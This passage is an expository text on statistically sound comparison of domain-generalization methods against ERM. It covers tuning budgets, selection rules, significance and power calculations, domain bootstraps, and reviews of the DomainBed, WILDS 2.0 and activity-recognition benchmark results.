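Batch normalization stores running means and variances of the activations, and the values stored in one checkpoint don't fit the averaged weights, so Liu and colleagues re-estimated them for the averaged networks from 500 batches of training data. Without this step, accuracy fell to 48.4%. They didn't re-estimate the statistics for the single checkpoints, so some of the 1.8 points could come from the re-estimation.

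Ensemble of Averages, a related method by Arpit and others, keeps a moving average of the weights in each of several independent runs and combines the predictions of the averaged networks. It should be even more stable, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and prediction by the number of runs.

Weight averaging doesn't guarantee a gain on every task. ERM++, which combines it with other changes to ERM, beat plain ERM by 0.8 points on new datasets in Napoli and Borin's experiments, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. SWAD has a stronger record on images, since it also ranked first with all three sets of starting weights in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

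As with augmentation, a new method that uses averaging should be compared with an ERM baseline that also uses it. ERM can reuse the checkpoints from its existing runs, so the simplified version needs no new training beyond updating the batch statistics.

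## A complete comparison, from written plan to significance test

This comparison uses the earlier invented example, in which three methods get 300 GPU-hours each, with Camelyon17 as the dataset. After reserving hours for ten final runs per method, the researchers have enough left for 90 tuning trials of ERM, 73 of method A, which adds a penalty, and 30 of method B, which trains the network in several rounds.

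### Writing the plan

The researchers write down their choices before the first run and store them somewhere that records the date, such as a public code repository. Otherwise the results tend to influence those choices. If method A is ahead after five epochs and behind after ten, a team that hopes A will win has a reason to choose five, even if nobody means to cheat.

Much of the plan covers choices from earlier steps: one network and augmentation for all three methods, a run length for each method, penalty ranges that include zero, and 20 evenly spaced validation scores per run. The plan should also cover failed runs. A run that diverges has already used its compute time, so it still counts, with whatever score it reached. If a machine crashes, the researchers repeat the run with the same seed.

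The plan also specifies the main comparisons (A against ERM and B against ERM at the test hospital), the statistical test, and the smallest difference that would matter.

### Drawing configurations and choosing one

A script draws all the configurations from a fixed random seed and saves them before training starts. All three methods can use the same first 30 learning rates, and ERM and A can share the next 43. A lucky draw then helps several methods, so the differences between them depend less on luck.

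After the trials, the script picks each method's configuration by its best validation accuracy at the fourth hospital. That accuracy shouldn't go in the results table. Suppose configurations differ in their long-run average with standard deviation $s$, and the seed adds noise with standard deviation $\tau$. If both are normal, the best of $n$ trials overstates its own configuration's average by an expected

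$$\frac{c_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}},$$

where $c_n$ is the multiplier from the tuning example. With $s$ and $\tau$ both at 2 points, this comes to 3.5 points for ERM's 90 trials and 2.9 for B's 30. Reporting these scores would therefore flatter every method, and ERM more than B.

The winning trial's test score is safer, because luck at the fourth hospital may not carry over to the fifth. But a network that happens to cope well with unfamiliar stains could do well at both. (If a hospital plans to deploy that very network, its test score is a fair estimate of how that network does. A comparison of methods asks what other people would get by training with the same settings.)

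The researchers train each chosen configuration ten more times with new seeds and select a checkpoint for each run by the same validation rule. They leave the winning trial out of the average.

In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues searched a grid with one seed, ran the five best settings with four more seeds, and chose the setting with the best average over all five seeds. This is much better than relying on one run, but the average still includes the run that put the setting on the shortlist. If luck had raised that run's score by 3 points, the average would be 0.6 points too high.

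### Opening the test set

The researchers now have 30 trained networks. One script scores them all on patches from the fifth hospital and saves every result, along with accuracy on the held-out patches from the training hospitals. The researchers don't change any settings after this. If a score of 50% (chance level) reveals a bug, they fix it and publish the results from before and after the fix.

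### Standard deviation and standard error

WILDS asks for ten replicates on Camelyon17 but only three on most other datasets. For $R$ replicates with scores $T_1,\dots,T_R$ and mean $\bar T$, the standard deviation and the standard error of the mean are

$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(T_r-\bar T)^2},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt R}.$$

A hospital that will train one model needs the standard deviation, while researchers comparing methods need the standard error. Adding replicates shrinks the standard error, but the standard deviation settles near a fixed value.

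Koh and colleagues report standard deviations. Many other papers report standard errors, which are 1.7 times smaller with three runs and 3.2 times smaller with ten, so readers have to check which one follows the "±".

A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half to six times the measured value. CORAL's measured standard deviation on iWildCam is 0.1, so the true one could easily be 0.5. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

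On PovertyMap, every method faces the same test countries in a given fold, so researchers should subtract one method's score from the other's within each fold and then average the differences. This removes much of the variation that comes from some countries being harder. ERM and CORAL both have a standard deviation of 0.06 over five folds. If their scores were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.038. If the scores had a correlation of 0.9 across folds, it would be 0.012. Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from each method's mean and standard deviation, so papers should publish the score for each fold.

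### Testing the Camelyon17 results

For two methods with independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{SD}_1^2}{R_1}+\frac{\text{SD}_2^2}{R_2}}.$$

Welch's t-test divides the difference by this number and allows for the uncertainty in both standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods had the same long-run average. The table shows the test applied to the 2021 baseline results, each from ten runs.

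| ERM compared with | ERM's lead | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 1.9 | 3.1 | −4.6 to 8.4 | 0.54 |
| IRM | 6.1 | 3.3 | −0.8 to 13.0 | 0.08 |
| CORAL | 10.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 to 17.5 | 0.003 |

Only the lead over CORAL is significant at the 5% level. It remains significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The result for Group DRO doesn't show that it performs the same as ERM, since the interval includes leads of several points for either method.

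A small p-value is evidence only that CORAL did worse with the settings it had. Most of those settings came from tuning ERM, so the comparison can still be unfair.

With three seeds, a lead that looks large may not be statistically significant. CORAL leads ERM on iWildCam by 1.8 points, or 2.4 standard errors, which would be significant with many runs. But nearly all the uncertainty here comes from three ERM runs, so the lead would need to be about 4.3 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is −1.4 to 5.0 points.

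A permutation test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. It shuffles the method names among the runs and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Three runs per method allow only 20 arrangements, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 0.10, however far apart the methods are. Ten runs per method allow 184,756 arrangements.

Suppose that in the invented comparison ERM scores 74.0 (6.0), A scores 80.5 (5.0) and B scores 76.5 (6.5), with standard deviations in brackets. A's lead over ERM is 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 11.7 and a p-value of 0.017, which is below Holm's threshold of 0.025 for two comparisons. B's lead is 2.5 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 8.4, so we can't tell from this experiment whether B is better or worse than ERM.

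A's result applies to the two chosen configurations. Another search could have chosen different ones, which adds about 2.5 points of uncertainty to the difference in the earlier tuning example. With that included, the total standard error would be about 3.5 points instead of 2.5, and A's lead would no longer be significant.

To measure this, the researchers could split the 300 hours into three searches, as DomainBed does. With three final runs per search, ERM would get 30 trials each time, A would get 24 and B would get 10. Under the same assumptions as before, each method would lose around half a point from the smaller search. Three searches are too few for a precise test, but they would show whether A wins every time.

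### How many runs a small difference needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of runs per method is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single runs and $\delta$ is the true difference. For ERM's standard deviation of 6.4 on Camelyon17, it gives these figures:

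| True difference | Runs per method | GPU-hours for ERM | GPU-hours for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7 | 21 | 53 |
| 5 points | 26 | 78 | 195 |
| 3 points | 72 | 216 | 540 |
| 2 points | 160 | 480 | 1,200 |
| 1 point | 640 | 1,920 | 4,800 |

(When the answer is below about ten, the formula is a run or so short.)

Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 160 runs per method, or about 185 if the other method varies as much as Group DRO. These figures are rough because the standard deviation of 6.4 was estimated from ten runs. That uncertainty alone means the number needed could be anywhere from about 75 to 540 runs per method.

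With ten replicates per method, the test has 80% power only for differences of roughly 8.5 points or more. Many papers report smaller gains on Camelyon17, and a test with ten seeds will usually not detect them even when they are real.

In the invented example, the researchers could move some hours from tuning to replicates. Doing 30 final runs per method lowers the detectable difference to just under 5 points and leaves the methods 70, 53 and 10 tuning trials. The smaller searches would lower B's score by about half a point and ERM's by about 0.1, so this looks worthwhile, though it puts B at a slight disadvantage.

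Other datasets need fewer runs. ERM's standard deviation on FMoW is 1.3 points, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about eight runs, still more than the default three.

### More seeds don't replace more hospitals

All these calculations concern the average score at one particular hospital. Suppose a method's lead over ERM varies between hospitals with standard deviation $\omega$, and the test uses $m$ hospitals. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the seed-to-seed standard deviations of the two methods' average scores, the uncertainty about the lead at hospitals in general is

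$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{R}}.$$

Extra seeds increase $R$, which shrinks only the second term. With $\omega$ at 5 points, $m=1$ and both seed deviations at 6.4, ten runs per method give a standard error of 5.8 points. With 160 runs each, it is still 5.1.

We can't estimate $\omega$ from one test hospital. It may be large, since in the 2021 results CORAL was 1.3 points ahead of ERM at the validation hospital and 10.8 points behind at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues warn that performance can vary substantially between domains, and that developers should take particular care not to overfit to the test set on datasets such as Camelyon17.

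Researchers could use each of the five hospitals as the test hospital in turn. This would take five searches per method, and the results wouldn't be comparable with the leaderboard. The five training sets would also overlap, so the results wouldn't be fully independent. But a lead at four or five hospitals would be far better evidence than a lead at one hospital, even one with a tiny p-value.

### Resampling domains

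Where the test set has many domains, researchers can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data they already have. On iWildCam, one round goes like this:

1. Draw 48 cameras at random from the 48 test cameras, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the photos from each drawn camera, twice if it came up twice.
3. Pick one replicate of each method at random.
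4. Compute both macro F1 scores on these photos and subtract.

After 10,000 rounds of resampling, the middle 95% of the differences in score is an interval for one method's lead over the other on cameras of this kind. Each round must score both methods on the same cameras, so that an easy sample raises both scores.

Resampling single photos would make the interval much too narrow, because photos from one camera share a background and often come from the same burst. For an accuracy of 71.6% on 42,791 independent photos, the standard error would be 0.2 points. If accuracy varied between cameras with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the mean accuracy across cameras would be 2.2 points.

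Koh and colleagues average macro F1 over the species present in the evaluation set, but a species that only one test camera recorded will be missing from about 36% of the samples. The plan therefore needs a further rule for macro F1, such as leaving missing species out of both methods' averages. The number of photos per camera also ranges from 1 to 8,494 across the dataset, so a few busy cameras can widen the interval a lot.

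With only three replicates, step 3 understates the seed noise by about 18%. If that noise is a large part of the total, the researchers should train more replicates.

The same method works for the 1,334 test reviewers on Amazon, where each round recomputes the 10th percentile, and for the 2,471 test repositories on Py150. The interval is rougher with only 14 batches on RxRx1 or 21 sessions on GlobalWheat. Zaveri's interval for his selection rule was based on 14 target domains and was almost two points wide. Resampling the five world regions on FMoW makes no sense, because they are the groups of interest and not a sample from a larger set.

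### A reporting checklist

A reader needs the following information to judge the comparison or repeat it. The right-hand column shows what the invented study would report.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Search space | Range and distribution of every hyperparameter, with a one-in-four chance of a zero penalty for A |
| Trials | 90, 73 and 30, including failed runs, plus any pilot runs |
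| Hours | 300 GPU-hours per method, covering tuning, validation and final runs |
| Hardware | GPU model and number, with no other jobs on the machine |
| Evaluation schedule | 20 evenly spaced validation scores per run |
| Selection rule | Highest accuracy at the fourth hospital, for both configuration and checkpoint |
| Trial scores | A file with one row per trial: settings, seed and every validation score |
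| Results | ID and OOD accuracy of all 30 final networks, plus means and standard deviations |

The file of trial scores saves other people the most work. With it, they can draw a curve of expected validation performance, apply another selection rule or check how close the second-best configuration came to the best. Koh and colleagues published the exact commands, code, software environment, data and trained weights for their experiments, so anyone can run the camera bootstrap on those models without training anything.

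### The checklist applied to four papers

**Trials and hours.** Chen and colleagues searched five configurations per algorithm instead of the 20 that DomainBed recommends, citing limited time and resources. They trained each configuration three times. The total of 1,260 runs matches four methods on 21 test domains. The runs took about ten days on four GPUs, or about 46 GPU-minutes each. They acknowledge that the methods may not have reached their full potential, but note that the limit was the same for all.

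Five trials may have held back the paper's own method, CMA, more than ERM, because CMA has two extra penalty weights to tune. But CMA had more computing time per step. On the three non-digit datasets, a step of its faster version took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long as a step of ERM.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes POGM, which trains a copy of the model on each domain and combines the copies' updates. The paper reports 20 configurations and the same number of steps for every method, with results averaged over three trials. Each round of POGM trains several copies, so readers can't work out how many hours it took from the step count alone.

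Sener and Koltun's *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* describes its tuning budget both as the one from the original WILDS experiments and as 20 random configurations per method. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since ERM's original search on Camelyon17 had only nine configurations. A list of trials for each row would show the actual budget and whether the ERM and CORAL rows are copies of the 2021 results, as seems likely.

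**Selection rule.** Chen et al. and Do et al. both lead with oracle results, and both say so. Chen et al. argue that this is more realistic because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain.

The choice greatly affects CMA's result. CMA led ERM by 2.3 points with oracle selection, but by only 0.2 points with pooled validation (68.3% to 68.1%), where Fishr scored higher than both at 68.6%.

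POGM's main result is an oracle average of 71.7%, compared with 70.8% for Fishr and 68.7% for ERM. Do and colleagues report both selection rules in experiments that fix one of POGM's hyperparameters at a time. In the setting with the best pooled average, POGM scored 70.5% with the oracle and 66.9% with pooled validation. DomainBed reports a pooled average of 67.0% for ERM on the same seven datasets. This suggests that POGM's advantage could be much smaller without test labels, but it doesn't rank the two methods, because a full search might have found better settings for POGM.

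**Individual results.** Two oddities in the tables show why raw scores are useful. On Terra Incognita, CMA's accuracy at one camera location was 44.7% with the oracle and 19.0% without it. At another location, it was 29.0% with the oracle and 37.7% without it. Swapping the two oracle figures would bring both into line with the other methods and leave the average unchanged, so this may be a mix-up of columns. Do and colleagues list POGM at 82.0% on VLCS in their main table but at 70.0% in a table of combined methods. The second figure matches POGM's OfficeHome score, so that column may have the wrong heading.

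Zaveri describes his search in enough detail for a reader to check the number of fits. He reports 2,688 fits for pooled validation, which works out to three seeds for each of 64 configurations on each of 14 targets. The leave-one-out stage has three training domains for each of the four Terra Incognita targets and nine for each of the ten SVIRO targets, or 102 cases. With 16 shortlisted configurations and three seeds per case, that makes 4,896 fits, which matches the number he reports.

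## What comparisons under equal conditions have found

Three large studies have each rerun many methods side by side. Each of them held most conditions equal, but not all.

| Study | What it compared | Equal for all methods | Unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | ERM and 8 other methods on 7 image datasets (45,900 networks) | Network, augmentation, training steps, 20 configurations, selection rule | Hours per run, number of hyperparameters |
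| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM and 7 methods that use unlabelled data, on 8 WILDS datasets (over 600 experiments) | Network, labelled data, 10 configurations, selection rule | Compute (about twice ERM's or more), batch size, extra pretraining for two methods |
| Napoli and Borin | ERM and 12 other objectives on phone-sensor data, with several networks and starting weights (410,400 runs) | Training steps, batch size, validation schedule, selection rule | Hours per run, configurations (2 for ERM, up to 10 for the others) |

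### DomainBed's nine methods

The first release of DomainBed compared nine methods. The table ranks them by average test accuracy with pooled validation. The second column of scores leaves out the two datasets of altered handwritten digits, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST.

| Method | Pooled | Pooled, no digits | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
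| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

(MLDG tries to learn how to generalize by rehearsing shifts between the training domains. C-DANN is a version of DANN that matches features separately within each class.)

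No method beats ERM by as much as a point under any selection rule. CORAL's 0.2-point lead with pooled validation is about the size of its standard error, if the errors on the seven datasets are independent. The largest lead is MMD's 0.9 points with leave-one-out, but MMD is slightly behind ERM when Colored MNIST is excluded.

The two MNIST datasets also make the methods look more alike than they are. With pooled validation, all nine methods scored between 97.9% and 98.1% on Rotated MNIST and between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST, so these two of the seven datasets hardly affect the ranking.

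Some methods beat ERM on individual datasets. Mixup was 1.5 points ahead on Office-Home and MMD was 2.1 points ahead on Terra Incognita, but Mixup was 1.4 points behind on PACS and MMD was 1.8 points behind on DomainNet. Testing eight methods against ERM on seven datasets gives 56 comparisons, so a few leads of this size could easily be due to chance.

IRM and Group DRO are at the bottom of the table, and most of their deficit comes from DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. Group DRO may have had a bad hyperparameter search range on that dataset, so its last place is weak evidence about the method. There is little reason to suspect a bias against IRM, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are both among its inventors.

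Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results they had found on four datasets, scoring 85.7% on PACS (against 84.5%), 77.4% on VLCS (against 75.9%), 67.5% on Office-Home (against 65.5%) and 98.0% on Rotated MNIST (against 97.2%). These comparisons weren't made under equal conditions. They suspect that ERM gained from a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They add that the result doesn't refute the earlier work, because other methods might gain from the same changes.

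Later summaries can overstate what DomainBed showed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes it as revealing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. That may well be true, but showing it would require rerunning the earlier experiments in their original setups with a well-tuned ERM, which DomainBed didn't do.

### Later methods on the DomainBed datasets

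A few later methods have done better. SWAD, which averages weights, led ERM by 3.3 points in the scores that Yu and colleagues collected. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compares several newer methods on PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, with pooled validation and three seeds. It proposes MESSI, whose network has six small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes for a given image. MESSI makes the features of two domains more similar only where both domains use the same expert.

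| Method | Network | Average accuracy | Training time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 1.0 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 58.1 | – |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 60.8 | – |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 61.9 | 2.0 |
| ERM | DeiT-S/16 | 61.9 | – |
| GMoE | DeiT-S/16 | 64.2 | 2.0 |
| MESSI, cheaper version | DeiT-S/16 | 64.3 | 4.2 |
| MESSI, full version | DeiT-S/16 | 66.2 | 12.4 |

(Times are multiples of ERM's time on ResNet-50. SAGM looks for flat regions of the loss, GMoE is an earlier network with experts, and DeiT-S/16 is a small vision transformer.)

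Replacing the network raised ERM's score by 2.1 points, as much as SAGM gained on the old network. On the new network, the full version of MESSI scored 4.3 points higher than ERM. In a control experiment on PACS, plain ERM scored 86.2%, ERM with MESSI's experts but none of its extra penalties scored 89.1%, and MESSI scored 90.9%. So 2.9 points of MESSI's 4.7-point gain on PACS came from the architecture and 1.8 from the new training objective. Aligning all domains with each other, as older methods do, lowered accuracy to 87.1%.

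The comparison gave every method the same optimization schedule but not the same training time. The lower-compute version of MESSI scores about the same as GMoE but takes twice as long per step. Training GMoE or ERM for as many hours as the full version of MESSI would show how much of the full version's remaining lead is due to compute.

CORAL's result is also a reason to be careful when comparing results across papers. CORAL is 1.7 points behind ERM here, but it was 0.3 points ahead on the same four datasets in the original DomainBed results. Both comparisons use the same datasets, the same network and a selection rule with the same name, so smaller choices can apparently reverse the order of two methods.

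### WILDS 2.0

Sagawa and colleagues gave the other methods unlabelled data and more compute than ERM, and most still scored lower. The table shows out-of-distribution (OOD) test scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows results for SwAV on the image datasets and masked language modelling on the two text datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV or masked LM |
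|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) | 30.3 (0.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (0.7) | 29.0 (2.0) |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) | 67.7 (8.2) | 71.0 (4.9) | 86.7 (1.7) | 91.4 (2.0) |
| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) | 33.7 (0.2) | 32.1 (2.0) | 37.8 (0.6) | 36.3 (1.0) |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) | – | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.05) |
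| GlobalWheat | 50.5 (1.7) | – | – | 42.7 (4.8) | – | 49.3 (3.7) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) | 19.7 (0.1) | – | 27.5 (0.1) | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 (1.6) | – | – | 66.9 (2.6) | – | – | 65.7 (2.3) |
| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.3 (1.1) | – | – | 53.9 (0.7) |

ERM has the higher mean in 30 of the 35 comparisons. The five exceptions are Noisy Student and SwAV, each on both Camelyon17 and FMoW, and one method that leads ERM by 0.3 points on CivilComments.

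SwAV's lead over ERM on Camelyon17 is the clearest, at 9.4 points or almost four standard errors. SwAV's score fell only from 92.3% at the training hospitals to 91.4% at the new test hospital, while ERM's fell from 90.6% to 82.0%. On FMoW, Noisy Student's 3.0-point lead is not quite significant with three seeds (p is about 0.06 by Welch's test), and SwAV's 1.5-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors.

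In all four cases, the method had unlabelled images from the test distribution. A hospital could often supply them, so the result matters in practice. But the test hospital is then no longer unseen, and the result doesn't show whether any method beats ERM with labelled training data alone.

On PovertyMap, all the methods did worse than ERM even though they had unlabelled images from the test countries. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the successful methods relied on augmentation, which is much better developed for photographs than for molecules, text or satellite images with seven colour channels. They also suggest that FixMatch failed on Camelyon17, where the otherwise similar Noisy Student succeeded, because FixMatch trains on its own predicted labels from the start. Noisy Student first trains a model fully on the labelled data and updates its predicted labels much more slowly.

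Some methods did worse than ERM even without a shift. On new photos from the training cameras in iWildCam, CORAL scored 40.5 and ERM 47.0. On PovertyMap's training countries, CORAL scored 0.54 and ERM 0.66. So CORAL did worse in new places partly because it had learned the task less well.

To check that their code worked, Sagawa and colleagues also trained the methods on DomainNet's photographs and tested them on its sketches. Here five of the six methods beat ERM's 35.9%:

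- FixMatch scored 50.2%, Noisy Student 39.7% and DANN 39.4%.
- SwAV scored 38.2% and Pseudo-Label 36.1%.
- CORAL was the exception, at 33.6%.

FixMatch was 14 points ahead of ERM on DomainNet's sketches and 11 points behind it on Camelyon17. The DomainNet result makes a serious bug in FixMatch unlikely, but the two tests also differed in how models were selected. The experimenters used labelled sketches from the test domain for DomainNet, which is oracle selection and was common in earlier papers, whereas for WILDS they used other domains. Some of the methods may have looked good on DomainNet partly because oracle selection made the right configuration easier to find.

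### Subpopulation shift

Balancing the data is a strong baseline when the test groups also occur in training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) noticed that the usual datasets for this problem have large imbalances between classes or groups. They compared the leading methods with two simple corrections: reweighting, which makes examples from small groups count for more, and subsampling, which discards examples from large groups until all groups are the same size. These baselines matched the state of the art, much as class-balanced ERM nearly matched Group DRO on CivilComments in 2021.

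Balancing also takes less compute. With groups of 90,000 and 10,000 examples, subsampling keeps 10,000 from each, so an epoch takes a fifth of the time. Balancing adds no hyperparameters, so a ten-trial search covers the balanced model as thoroughly as ERM, while Group DRO also has a step size to tune.

Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter much more for selecting a model than for training it. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether selection needs group labels at all. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health data, training over 10,000 models (about 42 per algorithm and dataset). Selecting models by their accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well, even without any group information.

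It's easy to see why this can work. If the groups within class $y$ don't overlap, and group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_{g\mid y}$ of the class, the accuracy of the class is

$$A_y=\sum_g \pi_{g\mid y}\,A_g\ \ge\ \min_g A_g.$$

If accuracy on a class is low, at least one group within it must therefore have accuracy that is as low or lower. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic. Model A classifies 97% of harmless comments and 50% of toxic ones correctly, while model B classifies 92% and 80% correctly. Model A has the higher average accuracy (92.3% against 90.8%), but selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose B. This rule can still miss a small group with low accuracy inside a class with high accuracy, which only group labels would reveal.

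B's drawback in the example is that it does worse on average. Yang and colleagues found a fundamental trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important metrics. They also found that existing algorithms improve robustness only for certain types of subpopulation shift, so a ranking from CivilComments may not apply to a dataset whose groups differ in another way.

### Activity recognition in 2026

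Napoli and Borin tested twelve alternatives to ERM for recognizing activities from phone sensors. In one experiment, they trained models on five datasets and tested them on a sixth. In the other, they trained on data from three positions on the body and tested on a fourth. They compared methods on the same targets using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the paired differences by size and check whether the positive or negative ones dominate.

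With the original networks and random starting weights, no alternative objective was significantly better than ERM on new datasets, and several were significantly worse. ERM++ was the strongest alternative on new datasets. On new positions, no alternative differed significantly from ERM. ERM's results are more impressive because it had only two configurations to choose from, fewer than the alternatives had.

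The average over all configurations gives an idea of what somebody would get without tuning.

| Objective | New dataset: runs above ERM | Mean difference | New position: runs above ERM | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM++ | 48% | −0.8 | 60% | +1.1 |
| Fish | 35% | −1.8 | 62% | +1.4 |
| CORAL | 33% | −2.0 | 52% | 0.0 |
| Group DRO | 31% | −1.6 | 53% | +0.4 |
| VREx | 21% | −7.0 | 52% | −1.0 |

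Changing the network helped more than changing the objective. A module called DDG, which combines templates into a different filter for each input, significantly raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points. On a transformer, one of the four networks, it raised accuracy by 5.7 points on new datasets and 6.5 on new positions.

Combinations of methods did better still. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% on new datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM. Adding pretraining on unlabelled data from the training domains gave the best result on new positions, 52.5%, which is 4.9 points above ERM. However, Napoli and Borin chose each combination's settings by validation but ranked the combinations by accuracy on the target. Thirteen objectives, five kinds of starting weights and four architectures make 259 combinations besides plain ERM, and with so many, the best score will be partly due to luck. Luck is a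 less likely explanation for DDG's success, since all ten leading combinations on new datasets include it.

Beating ERM was also easier on new positions, where 229 combinations did so, than on new datasets, where only 49 did. Testing only on new positions would have made nearly every combination look helpful.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time may miss gains from combining methods. On a small convolutional network tested on new positions, ERM++ alone lost 0.5 points and DDG alone lost 0.2, but the two together gained 5.3. That gain is probably an overestimate, because the combination stood out for being part of the winning pipeline. Still, a method that fails to beat ERM on one network could be useful on another, and the only way to find out is to test the combinations.

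No rerun of this size on the WILDS datasets appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The recent paper closest in aim, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, standardizes networks, data splits, hyperparameters and model selection for nine methods that combine several kinds of input.

### Do penalties on domain differences help?

The results suggest that penalizing the differences between training domains rarely improves much on ERM. The methods that did beat ERM mostly changed something else, such as the network, the pretraining or the sampling.

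Nguyen and colleagues offer a reason why such penalties might even do harm. Let $Z$ be the features, $Y$ the label and $D$ the domain, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They consider methods that maximize

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}I\big(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}\big).$$

The first term rewards features that predict the label. The sum penalizes features that, for a given label, indicate which of two domains an example comes from. Each additional domain adds nonnegative terms to the sum, so the best achievable value of the objective can't rise. If the features have to match exactly across all domains, the information they carry about the label can't rise either. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, which makes 29,403 pairs to match.

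They tested this on rotated and coloured digits, adding training domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. With a penalty weight of 1, CORAL's accuracy peaked at 72.0% and had fallen by 2.6 points at the largest number of domains. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.7% and fell by 7.9 points. The theory applies only loosely to CORAL, because CORAL averages over pairs instead of summing them, and because adding domains leaves fewer examples in each, which makes each domain's statistics noisier. But the result is consistent with the 2021 WILDS search on Camelyon17, which selected the lowest available penalty weight for both CORAL and IRM.

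MESSI's 1.8-point gain on PACS is the best evidence for aligning domains. If an independent rerun reproduces it, alignment can help when the method chooses carefully which domains to align.

### Are the budgets too small?

ERM may also have won because ten or twenty trials were too few for the more complex methods.

More trials would also help ERM. Going from 20 to 200 trials raises the multiplier for the expected best score from 1.87 to 2.75. In the earlier example, where each unit of the multiplier adds one point of test accuracy, every method would gain about 0.9 points. Another method would catch up with ERM only if its configurations varied more than ERM's, or if validation identified its good configurations more reliably. Greater variation is plausible for a method with many hyperparameters.

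The activity-recognition results are evidence against the second. For combinations of three changes, selecting checkpoints by validation captured only 53% of the gain available at the best checkpoint on new datasets, and 26% on new positions. A larger search won't help much if the selection rule doesn't pick the best model.

Longer training runs don't look promising there either. The checkpoints with the best validation scores came on average between steps 4,700 and 6,800 of 10,000, depending on the network, and the checkpoints that did best on the target domain came earlier. This may not hold on WILDS, where CORAL and IRM clearly underfit the molecule dataset in 2021.

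### Can the benchmarks reward a better method?

IRM and similar methods are designed to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, such as a colour that happens to correlate with the label in the training domains. Avoiding a shortcut can improve a model's benchmark score only if the shortcut predicts the label poorly enough in the test domain.

Suppose a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, and its colour gives the right label 90% and 80% of the time in two training domains. If colour is still right 78% of the time in the test domain, a model that relies on colour beats one that relies on shape, even though the shift has made colour less accurate. The shape model wins only if colour drops below 75%. Even then, pooled validation would choose the colour model, because colour averages 85% on the training domains. So the selection rule must also be able to choose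 the better model.

In such a benchmark, models that score higher on familiar domains will usually score higher on new ones, and ERM, which simply maximizes accuracy on familiar data, will be hard to beat.

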